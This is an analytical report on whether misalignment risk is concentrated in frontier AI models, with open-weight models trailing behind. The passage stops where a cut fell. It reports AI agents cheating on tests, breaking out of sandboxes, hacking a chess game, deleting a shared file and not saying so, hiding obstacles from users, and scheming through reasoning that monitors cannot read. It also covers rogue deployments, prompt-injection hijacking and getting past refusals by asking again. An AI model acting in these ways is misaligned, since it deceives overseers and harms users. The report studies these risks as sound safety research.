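# Whether misalignment risk is concentrated in frontier AI models while open-weight models trail behind

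## The claim and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, so people can use the model only through the developer's own service. The most capable models have mostly been closed, with the best open-weight models some months behind. Many AI safety researchers find this somewhat reassuring. They reason that if AI systems ever begin to act against human control, the most capable systems will do it first, and a handful of companies run those on their own machines. Publishing a model that trails by some months would then add little to this danger, even though it gives real help to people who want to do harm.

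The view that most misalignment risk lies in a few leading models has no settled name, but "the concentration claim" describes it. Whether it is true matters for policy. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes an open letter of July 2026 in which Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies supported open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said that it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", a phrase that doesn't specify which capabilities count as dangerous.

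As of December 2026, the leading developers of closed models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, mainly Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models) and Alibaba (the Qwen models). "Closed" and "open-weight" describe models more than companies, since OpenAI sells closed models and has also published the weights of smaller ones.

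### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In this report, "parameters" and "weights" both mean the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are roughly what the developer wants. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through the weights in a long sequence of multiplications and additions. The software for this is short and public. Nearly all the money and skill went into the weights, so anyone with the file of weights and enough chips to run it has the model. They can also train it further on new examples, which engineers call fine-tuning.

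Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, describes the control this gives the developer. The developer can watch for abuse and interrupt it, decide who gets an account, ban those who break the rules, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model altogether. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends this control, because copies spread to private machines that nobody else can see into.

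Developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once they release its weights. They commonly train models to refuse harmful requests, and the released weights retain that training, but anyone who has the weights can change them to remove it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. A search for "uncensored" brings them up (Casper, 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). Often fine-tuning isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

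Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and they don't have to worry that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

These losses apply equally when a model misbehaves by itself, though people usually discuss them in terms of bad users. Suppose a company discovers, three months after release, that its model quietly sabotages certain kinds of code. If the model is closed, the company can search its records for earlier cases, retrain the model and switch off the old version the same day. If the weights are public, the company can issue a warning and release a better model, but it can't make people switch.

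### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much having the model increases that person's ability to do harm. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. A hospital's network could go down through misuse, if a criminal told a model to break into it, or through misalignment, if a model working on an unrelated task broke in to get more computing power. A model that does exactly what its user wants can be very useful to a criminal without posing any misalignment risk.

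People who worry about misalignment most fear loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which the systems end up holding power over the world. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use", and loss of control under "malfunctions", along with ordinary unreliability.

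Misuse and misalignment can overlap. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, a person would have intended the harm and the result would still have been a loss of control. Cases like this are much easier to bring about with open weights, because no company controls the developer's access to the model.

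Propensity is how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. It is separate from how much damage the model can do. A weak model that misbehaves constantly may do less damage than a strong one that misbehaves once in a million tasks, if that task is important.

### The argument in five premises

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Companies usually use models internally before releasing them, so the internal frontier is ahead of the public frontier, which includes only released models. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The concentration claim combines five premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

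1. *The risk from misalignment rises steeply with capability.* Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, treats the rise itself as common ground in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (2025). The premise would fail if trailing models turned out to misbehave so much more often than leading ones that the difference in propensity outweighed the difference in ability. It would also fail if the risk levelled off at a point that both kinds of model had already passed.

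2. *Open-weight models trail closed ones.* This would fail if an open-weight model matched the best closed models in the abilities that matter for escaping control, such as hacking or working unsupervised for days. An average over many tests could hide such a match. On hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026.

3. *The lag lasts at least until models reach dangerous levels and people have responded.* Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and usually stronger one, could shorten it. So could a theft of weights, or a decision by a leading company to publish its best model. AI research done by AI could push the other way, if the companies with the strongest models speed up their own work the most. A lag that shrank to a few weeks would break the premise.

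4. *People can turn the lead into something useful.* That might be a warning to the rest of the world, a fix that other developers can adopt, or a defence that the stronger models help to build. This would fail if companies saw trouble and kept quiet, if the fixes worked only on models whose operators chose to apply them, or if attack were so much easier than defence that six months of preparation hardly helped.

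5. *Below some level of capability, a misaligned model cannot do catastrophic harm.* The most direct refutation would be a model well short of the frontier that managed autonomous replication and adaptation: obtaining money and computers, running copies of itself and adjusting to obstacles, all without human help, and doing it well enough to cause harm on a catastrophic scale. A less direct one would come from elicitation, the drawing out of what a model can do by prompting, tools or further training. A model may sit below the dangerous level on the day of its release and above it two years later, once people have learned how to get more out of it, and by then nobody can recall it.

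The first two premises are enough to conclude that danger will appear first at the frontier. Concluding that publishing the weights of trailing models adds little risk also requires some combination of the other three, and most of the disagreement is about those three.

### Who holds the claim

The fullest public account of the claim comes from a critic, Andrew Dickson. In August 2024 he spent a week at Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety researchers work. He asked several who study the control of AI systems why their field looked almost entirely at models inside the leading companies, and whether powerful open models were not also a major source of the same risk. They were generally much less worried about open models. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, Dickson (2025) reported the answer he heard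 most often and named it "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem", where "labs" means the companies at the frontier.

According to the reasoning he reported, the best models inside the companies will stay far enough ahead that any loss-of-control risk will appear in them first. The gap will then give the world time to react before open models reach the same level. Dickson then summarized the position in a stronger form, saying that once developers see the danger, they will choose to stop releasing open models or others will force them to, so no model capable of causing a loss of control will ever reach the public.

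That last part goes beyond the two steps, since someone could accept both and still expect a reaction other than a halt to releases. One researcher who works on control techniques did roughly that in a comment under the post, arguing that controlled or aligned models held by the stronger developers could defend against misaligned ones elsewhere. Dickson's own objections mostly concern the halt. He doubts that companies would disclose what they found, that experts would agree on what it meant, or that every developer and government would then act.

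This is weak evidence of what the field believes. It is one week of conversations, retold by someone who disagreed with what he heard, and his sense that some version of the position is the majority view is only an impression. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), he wrote that the most common argument by far was still that closed models will be too far ahead, at the times that matter, for open ones to pose a serious threat. He also pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on AI risk without mentioning open models. The omission is consistent with the claim but does not show that Amodei holds it.

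Statements from people who hold the view under their own names are better evidence. Alexander wrote in August 2026 that the takeover threat from open weights "would be limited", because closed models lead by about six months, which gives time to warn people and prepare. He found misuse more troubling and judged it by a separate argument. Greenblatt takes a similar view in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025). He expects most deaths from AI to result from extremely powerful later systems, though he also takes the harm from misuse of open weights seriously.

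### Three versions of the claim

People who say that open-weight models pose little misalignment risk can mean quite different things by it.

People who make this claim may mean that trailing models are safe because today's open-weight models are too weak to do catastrophic harm on their own initiative, whatever aims they have. This reading depends almost entirely on there being a capability level below which misaligned models cannot do much, and it covers only particular models at a particular date, so it gives no assurance about next year's models.

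They may instead mean that trailing models will become dangerous later. If frontier models cross some dangerous level in January and the lag is six months, open-weight models cross it in July, so the lag reduces risk only through what people do in those six months. The "Mainly a Labs Problem" position is a strict version of this view, which holds that people should stop the July release. AISI reasons similarly about hacking when it describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, although its concern there is misuse.

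Or they may mean that trailing models will be dangerous but will add little to the risk from closed models. Alexander's essay argues that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open weights are not disrupting something the big companies have under control. If the companies do learn how, they will have aligned systems stronger than anything the hobbyists can run. Dickson's second post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ... Don't Include Open Source AI* (2025), complained that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI quickly surpasses human ability, left out open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, took Alexander's second point further in his reply. He said that some minor lab might well publish the equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but that an "army of superintelligences" would by then be at work in the economy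 and the military, and could find and stop most people who tried to do damage with it. He added that he was not confident of this.

"Little" in this third version is relative to the risk from closed models. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models have a one per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That adds little if closed models have a twenty per cent chance. But if the companies cut the risk from their own models to a tenth of a per cent, the same one per cent would be most of the remaining risk, unless the aligned frontier models also reduced it by defending everyone else. So this version depends heavily on defence working, and more heavily the better the companies do at alignment.

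The versions lead to different policies. Someone who thinks trailing models are safe has no misalignment-related reason to object to releasing them now. Someone who thinks they will be dangerous later should want a point at which releases stop, or at least a plan for the months before dangerous ones arrive. Someone who thinks they add little to the risk could let releases continue past that point and focus on the frontier instead. The same evidence can also refute one version without refuting another. For example, an open-weight model that escaped and kept itself running for a month would count against the first version but hardly affect the third.

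In conversation, people switch between these meanings without noticing. Dickson raised this problem when he asked Kokotajlo how a rogue AI with 2027 capabilities could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028. The model would be no weaker a year later, so any answer has to depend on how the rest of the world has changed.

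## Why misalignment risk should rise with capability

A more capable model can be more dangerous for several reasons, and not all of them imply that a model behind the frontier is safer. In an April 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt distinguishes the main ones: serious misalignment becomes more likely and harder to detect, people use the model more and give it more access, and the model gets better at doing damage if it tries.

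### How capability adds to the danger

Greenblatt is mainly concerned with what he calls egregious misalignment. He uses the term for a model that strategically deceives its developers and works against them, when they have neither noticed this nor trained it out, and not for ordinary corner-cutting.

Greenblatt expects this to become more likely mostly because of opaque reasoning. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, in a chain of thought that developers can read. If a model can only plan a deception by writing the plan down, a developer has a good chance of catching it. A model that can work out the plan internally, in the numbers it computes between one word and the next, leaves no such record. Greenblatt expects this ability to grow as models improve, though he isn't sure how closely it will track their other abilities. Redwood Research (2026) later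 tried to measure it by giving models tasks from 43 benchmarks without any chain of thought and estimating how long a task, in human working time, each model could complete half the time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, also treats opaque reasoning as a relevant capability, along with keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively.

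Training methods also affect the risk. Greenblatt expects more of models' capability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the developer rewards a model according to how its finished work scores. A model can raise its score by doing better work or by fooling whoever does the scoring. He also expects future models to pass themselves notes made of numbers instead of words ("neuralese"), which people couldn't read. One reader replied to the Redwood Research post that alignment is easier at low capability because people can still judge a weak model's work while training it. Once they can't, the reader argued, their errors of judgment shape what the model learns. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous capability before release.

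Capability also affects what people let a model do. When Greenblatt wrote, companies rarely used AI where mistakes would be very costly, and they usually limited what a model could access and had people check its output. He thought this was mostly because the models weren't good enough, and expected companies to run better ones autonomously on a massive scale because that would be so productive. Another reader asked how being given access differs from gaining power. Greenblatt answered that people grant access deliberately, whereas a model gains power in a way its creators don't want, probably by subterfuge. The reader objected that a clever middle manager who always cooperates with a passive chief executive can still gain more and more power over the company. The objection is fair if the worry is a gradual loss of control, but the distinction still helps when comparing models, because whoever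 runs a model decides how much access to give it.

The last reason is that more capable models are better at causing harm. A model working in its intended role might slowly weaken a company's computer security, or sabotage its safety research in ways that look like honest mistakes. It might also escape the company's control and run unsupervised, which is harder if the company has prepared for the attempt. Taking over the world is even harder, because the model would have to outcompete humanity. Greenblatt stresses that this would be true even if the company were as reckless as possible and escape were easy.

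### Risk as a product

These reasons fit together more clearly as a multiplication:

risk = P(serious misalignment) × P(opportunity) × P(success)

The second probability assumes that the model is misaligned, and the third assumes that it also has an opportunity. This breakdown is this report's own; Greenblatt lists mechanisms without multiplying probabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, uses a similar breakdown in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which sorts evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

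Because the risk is the product of three factors, it could rise steeply even if no single factor does. Doubling each factor raises the risk eightfold, and increasing each by about 2.7 times raises it twentyfold. A low value for any one factor also keeps the risk low, so a model that is probably misaligned may pose little danger if it has no access to anything important.

Whether a trailing model is safer depends on what drives each risk factor, which could be the model's absolute capability, its capability relative to other AIs and to defenders, or the way people deploy it. Factors driven by absolute or relative capability directly support the claim that risk is concentrated in frontier models, though they support different versions of it.

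The probability of serious misalignment depends mostly on a model's absolute capability and its training. A model that can plan a deception without writing anything down can do so whether or not a stronger model exists elsewhere. A trailing model should therefore be less likely to be egregiously misaligned than the leader is today, but about as likely once it reaches the leader's present level, assuming its developer trains it about as well. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model that starts with largely benign motives can develop dangerous ones during use, and calls this the most plausible route to consistent adversarial misalignment in the near future. If so, even a perfect test on release day wouldn't rule out serious misalignment later.

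A model's opportunity to cause harm depends mainly on how it is deployed, though capability has some influence because the best models tend to get the most demanding work. A bank could give a trailing open-weight model the same passwords it would give a leading closed one, and might do so more readily because the data would stay on its own machines. It might also monitor the model less closely than a frontier developer would. Opportunity therefore doesn't directly support the claim that risk is concentrated in frontier models, and in some settings it could count against it.

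A misaligned model's success depends heavily on how capable it is relative to the people and AIs opposing it. It has to outwit its reviewer, which may be a stronger AI, to sabotage work undetected, and it has to beat humans and their AI systems combined to take over. Kokotajlo relied on this reasoning when he discounted the danger from a 2027-level model published in 2028. A trailing model could be permanently safer in this respect, provided that defenders use the stronger systems.

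Publishing the weights removes one of the obstacles in Greenblatt's account. A closed model has to get its weights out of the company to run elsewhere, but anyone can already copy an open-weight model. The open-weight model would still have to obtain computers and keep people from shutting it down.

### A model one step behind

Greenblatt estimates the risk at three levels of AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up AI research. He guesses that models that triple the pace of research pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to 5% for models that speed research up tenfold and 25% for models just able to automate it fully. Each percentage is the chance of takeover that someone would accept in exchange for eliminating the risk, so it also accounts for lesser harms. He calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties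 of the systems.

They also describe what he calls "basically unmitigated" risk, which is the risk from a hypothetical company that makes no specific effort against hidden, egregious misalignment but still takes any precautions that are useful for other reasons.

Suppose a trailing model is always one of these steps behind the leader. When the leader speeds up research tenfold, the trailing model speeds it up threefold, and the leader's risk is 5% while the trailing model's is 0.25%. When the leader fully automates the research, the trailing model speeds it up tenfold, and the risks are 25% and 5%. Most of the risk is at the frontier in both cases, as the concentration claim predicts. But the trailing model's own risk has risen twentyfold, and it has grown from a twentieth of the leader's risk to a fifth.

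If the trailing model keeps advancing, its risk must eventually grow as a share of the leader's, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. Once a model carries a 25% risk, no stronger model can carry more than four times as much. Risk therefore can't keep rising steeply with capability forever, though the leader may still pose the larger risk.

If misalignment risk comes mainly from absolute capability, meaning what a model can do, a lag also delays the trailing model's risk without removing it. On these numbers, a model that reaches full automation a year after the leader would carry the same 25% risk at that point, unless something else has changed. But if the risk comes mainly from relative capability, meaning that the model is stronger than everything that could stop it, a trailing model may never carry it.

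How many months a step takes is unclear and may change. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, and thought that four or five years' worth of progress might then follow in a single year. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal two years or more of progress at the present pace. How long the gap lasts would also depend on whether trailing developers sped up as much.

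A more basic problem with applying these numbers to open weights is that Greenblatt was estimating the risk from a company deploying the models itself. Publishing the weights could make the risk lower or higher. Inside a leading company, a misaligned model might sabotage safety research or engineer bad values into the next, stronger model, and a copy of an open-weight model on a rented server has no such access. But the company can monitor its own model and switch it off, which it can't do with copies that other people run. So the 5% estimate for tenfold acceleration doesn't cover publishing such a model, and Greenblatt doesn't say in the post whether that risk would be higher or lower.

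The word "unmitigated" may also apply unequally to frontier and open-weight models. If precautions cut the frontier model's risk by a factor of twenty, from 5% to 0.25%, it would pose no more risk than an unmitigated model one step behind. Greenblatt (2025) thinks effort matters on roughly this scale. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, he puts the chance of takeover between 7% and 75%, depending on how seriously companies and governments try to prevent it. These estimates are for whole scenarios, not individual models, but the range is about elevenfold, which is larger than the gap between his figures for tenfold acceleration and full automation.

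Assessments of actual models with precautions in place have put the risk far below the later figures in Greenblatt's series. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In August Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The August assessment covered an internal system called Model 2, which Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The rating moved in the direction Greenblatt predicts, but a change between two verbal ratings can't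 show how steeply risk rises with capability.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expects egregious misalignment to become plausible, which he defines as more than 5% likely, well before the overall risk passes the equivalent of a 3% chance of takeover. He is less sure of this if chains of thought stay readable. On this view, the chance of misalignment rises early, while low opportunity and a low chance of success hold the overall risk down for a while. For example, a model with a 10% chance of serious misalignment would pose a risk of only 0.5% if the combined probability of opportunity and success were 5%. An open-weight model like this could be fairly safe on the day it was published, but opportunity and success are the factors most likely to change after release.

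### Will better training flatten the curve?

Customers dislike misbehaviour, so developers have strong reasons to train it out of their models. If they get better at this faster than the models get more dangerous, the first factor could fall as capability rises. Some measurements are consistent with this. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 18.5% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model and 12.5% for the largest.

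Evidence on the effect of model size alone is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to hit performance targets and compared larger and smaller models within two families. The larger models behaved worse in one family and better in the other. The paper's proposed explanation is that capability amplifies whatever already guides the model's plan. As capability increases, a model that mainly pursues the target finds cleverer ways to game it, while a model that has learned the safety rule gets better at noticing when a shortcut would break it. If so, the quality of training matters more as models become more capable.

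Experiments in which researchers deliberately degrade a model tend to find larger effects in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied fine-tuning on insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Across 13 models, size explained about 45% of the variation in how much alignment worsened. Models above 200 billion parameters drove the correlation, and the smallest barely changed. The largest effect was in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, when researchers repeatedly trained each one on its own outputs. The damage grew steadily with size, apparently because larger models pick up more from cues in their prompts. That paper counted compliance with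 harmful requests as misalignment, though this is closer to misuse. Both experiments suggest that careless fine-tuning, which anybody who downloads an open-weight model can do, harms large models more, but neither shows that large models become misaligned without such training.

Greenblatt gives another reason to doubt that training will solve the problem. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he described models that oversell their work, hide problems and cheat on hard tasks. He gave about a 70% chance that this particular behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to check. In the August interview, he suggested that companies might reduce the rate of cheating to a level customers could tolerate, while the remaining cases became more severe. Models' measured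 propensity to misbehave could then fall on every published test even as the risk rose.

He also found that misalignment is more common when people push models near their limits. This complicates the claim that risk is concentrated in frontier models, though he doesn't make that point. If users give a trailing model the same job as a leading one, the trailing model is nearer its limit, so it may cheat more often. It would usually cheat less skilfully, so the difference in how often they cheat isn't enough to show which model is riskier.

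Some people doubt that capable models will scheme at all, meaning perform well in training in order to protect their own long-term goals. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models like DeepSeek's R1 know a great deal about AI training, can reason at length about consequences and sometimes cheat, yet their chains of thought show no trace of scheming in ordinary training environments. This is true even of R1-Zero, a version whose developers did not train its chain of thought to look harmless. These findings are evidence against the idea that scheming appears as soon as a model is smart enough to think of it. They are weaker evidence against Greenblatt's main mechanism, which concerns models that no longer need to write their reasoning down.

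Automating research might also make oversight easier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and argues that automation could widen or narrow it. AI systems produce more work for people to check, but they can also help with the checking. Companies may still decline to pay for checks that slow them down.

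### Accidents instead of plots

Another doubt concerns the form that failures will take. Greenblatt's worst cases involve a model that pursues the wrong goal consistently and well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures become more like this as models improve. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

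error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and much of it is variance if its wrong answers differ. Researchers in one study called the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In every setting they measured, this share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a toy problem, where the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure for minimising a function, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

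"The Hot Mess of AI" concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. That would somewhat weaken the claim that risk is concentrated in frontier models, because a model can cause an accident without being able to outwit humanity, and the severity of the accident depends largely on what people have connected the model to.

The conclusion drew sharp criticism. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong user called RobertM pointed out that the measure is only a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can score as highly "incoherent" if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. He also read most of the experiments as showing that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size. *Another short critique of the Anthropic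 hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. The research team replied that some of the writing did overstate what the work implies for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure.

The critics are right about the ratio. Risk depends on how much consistent, goal-directed misbehaviour remains in absolute terms, and a falling share of a falling error can't establish that amount. Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had well-specified goals. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve in cases where developers reward the wrong thing, which is the situation Greenblatt describes.

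### Harm that needs less capability

The argument that misalignment risk rises steeply with capability is strongest for takeover, which would require a highly capable model. Smaller harms require less. A model that deletes a hospital's records doesn't have to hold power afterwards, and one that leaves a flaw in widely used software may only need to get past a busy reviewer.

A model's chance of causing a given kind of harm, if it tries, rises over some range of capability and then levels off near 100%. If a frontier model would succeed 95% of the time and a trailing model 90%, any large difference in risk between them must come from how often each misbehaves and how much access it has. A trailing model might therefore be years away from posing a takeover risk but already be about as dangerous as a frontier model in a hospital's computer system.

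In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents didn't have the means to make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. Open-weight models that later match those internal systems will have similar means, but the people running them may have much weaker security and monitoring than the four companies had.

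## What tests and incidents show about misaligned behaviour

It is easier to measure how often a model misbehaves than how much harm its misbehaviour could do. Many tests look for cheating, also called reward hacking, in which a model passes the checks on its work without doing the task as intended. A model might edit the tests its code has to pass, or search the web for the answers. Cheating is much milder than the hidden, strategic deception that worries Greenblatt most, but it is misalignment in the plain sense that nobody asked for it, and it happens often enough to measure.

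### Cheating rates don't follow capability

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

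| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Closed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Open | 16.6% to 44.1% |
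| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | Closed | 62.8% |

The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the strongest models would have the highest rates if cheating simply rose with capability. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order among the lowest few means little, but they cannot explain the difference between 4% and 50%.

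The rate of misaligned behaviour can change quickly between versions of the same model. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened, and counted the scenarios in which they used files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was also better than Mythos 5 at finding security flaws.

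AISI's results show no clear trend. It ran five closed models 475 times each on hacking exercises with set limits, and counted attempts to go outside those limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance could move each figure by about three percentage points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. All five rates may be too low, because AISI's AI monitor could have missed some cheating.

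Other evidence does suggest that more capable models misbehave more. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* an experiment by Palisade Research, which told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of runs, and the later o3 hacked it in 88%. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argued that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

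These findings are compatible because capability is only one factor in how often a model cheats. Training can also teach or remove cheating. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that complex cheating became more common during one training run and that the training then reinforced it. OpenAI has since expanded the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model's final rate of cheating depends on how much its developer's training taught cheating and how much it removed, and the most capable models now come from companies that have put a lot of work into removing it.

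Misbehaviour also depends on the task. The models Palisade tested had no honest way to win, and o3 never won a game fairly. This fits Greenblatt's observation that models misbehave more near the limits of their ability, since a task that is hard for one model may be impossible for another.

Agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that passing the visible tests would be enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it. Many carried the habit to a new problem, where 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier submissions. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's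 cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

A cheating rate therefore describes a model's behaviour in a particular setting. The same model could cheat 2% of the time in one setting and 94% in another. A customer who runs hundreds of cooperating agents may also see behaviour that would not appear in tests of single agents.

### Low propensity and high ability

GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least in Gray Swan's test, but it is also one of the most capable hackers among AI models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. Even one lapse by GPT-6.2 Astra in a real company's network could therefore be serious.

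According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models could find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. Better understanding of the rules doesn't seem to be enough to prevent cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, and Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

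In Gray Swan's figures, the open-weight models cheated about 20 to 55 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and about 4 to 11 times as often as Claude Fable 5.2. For a frontier model to pose the greater risk, as the first premise of the concentration claim requires, its greater ability would have to make its average act of misbehaviour more harmful by at least roughly the same factor.

A trailing model's chance of successfully taking over might plausibly be thousands of times lower than a frontier model's, or practically zero. A gap that large is much less plausible for deleted files or sabotaged records, where both models could do nearly all the possible damage. For that kind of harm, the evidence suggests that a typical open-weight model is currently more dangerous than the best closed models in the same job, if users take the same precautions.

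This comparison makes the big assumption that cheating can stand in for all misbehaviour. A model that takes shortcuts in a coding task may have no tendency to seek power, and one that conceals long-term aims might be careful not to cheat where anyone could notice. Even the more common kinds of misbehaviour don't always rise and fall together. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers under "blocker deception". Gray Swan's cheating rate doesn't measure this problem, though users would want to know about it.

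### How open-weight models compare

Gray Swan's test applies the same measure to open-weight and closed models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, and only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. But four open-weight models are a small sample, and the best of them had a slightly lower rate than the closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The developer seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights, and the two developers with the lowest rates happen to keep their best models closed.

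The ranking of models also depends on what is tested. Gray Swan tests whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's newest Gemini models did well on this, according to Faisal. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Resistance to hijacking affects how often an agent acts against its user's wishes, whatever its own tendencies.

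Combining different benchmarks to get a larger sample of open-weight models is risky, because they define and detect cheating in different ways:

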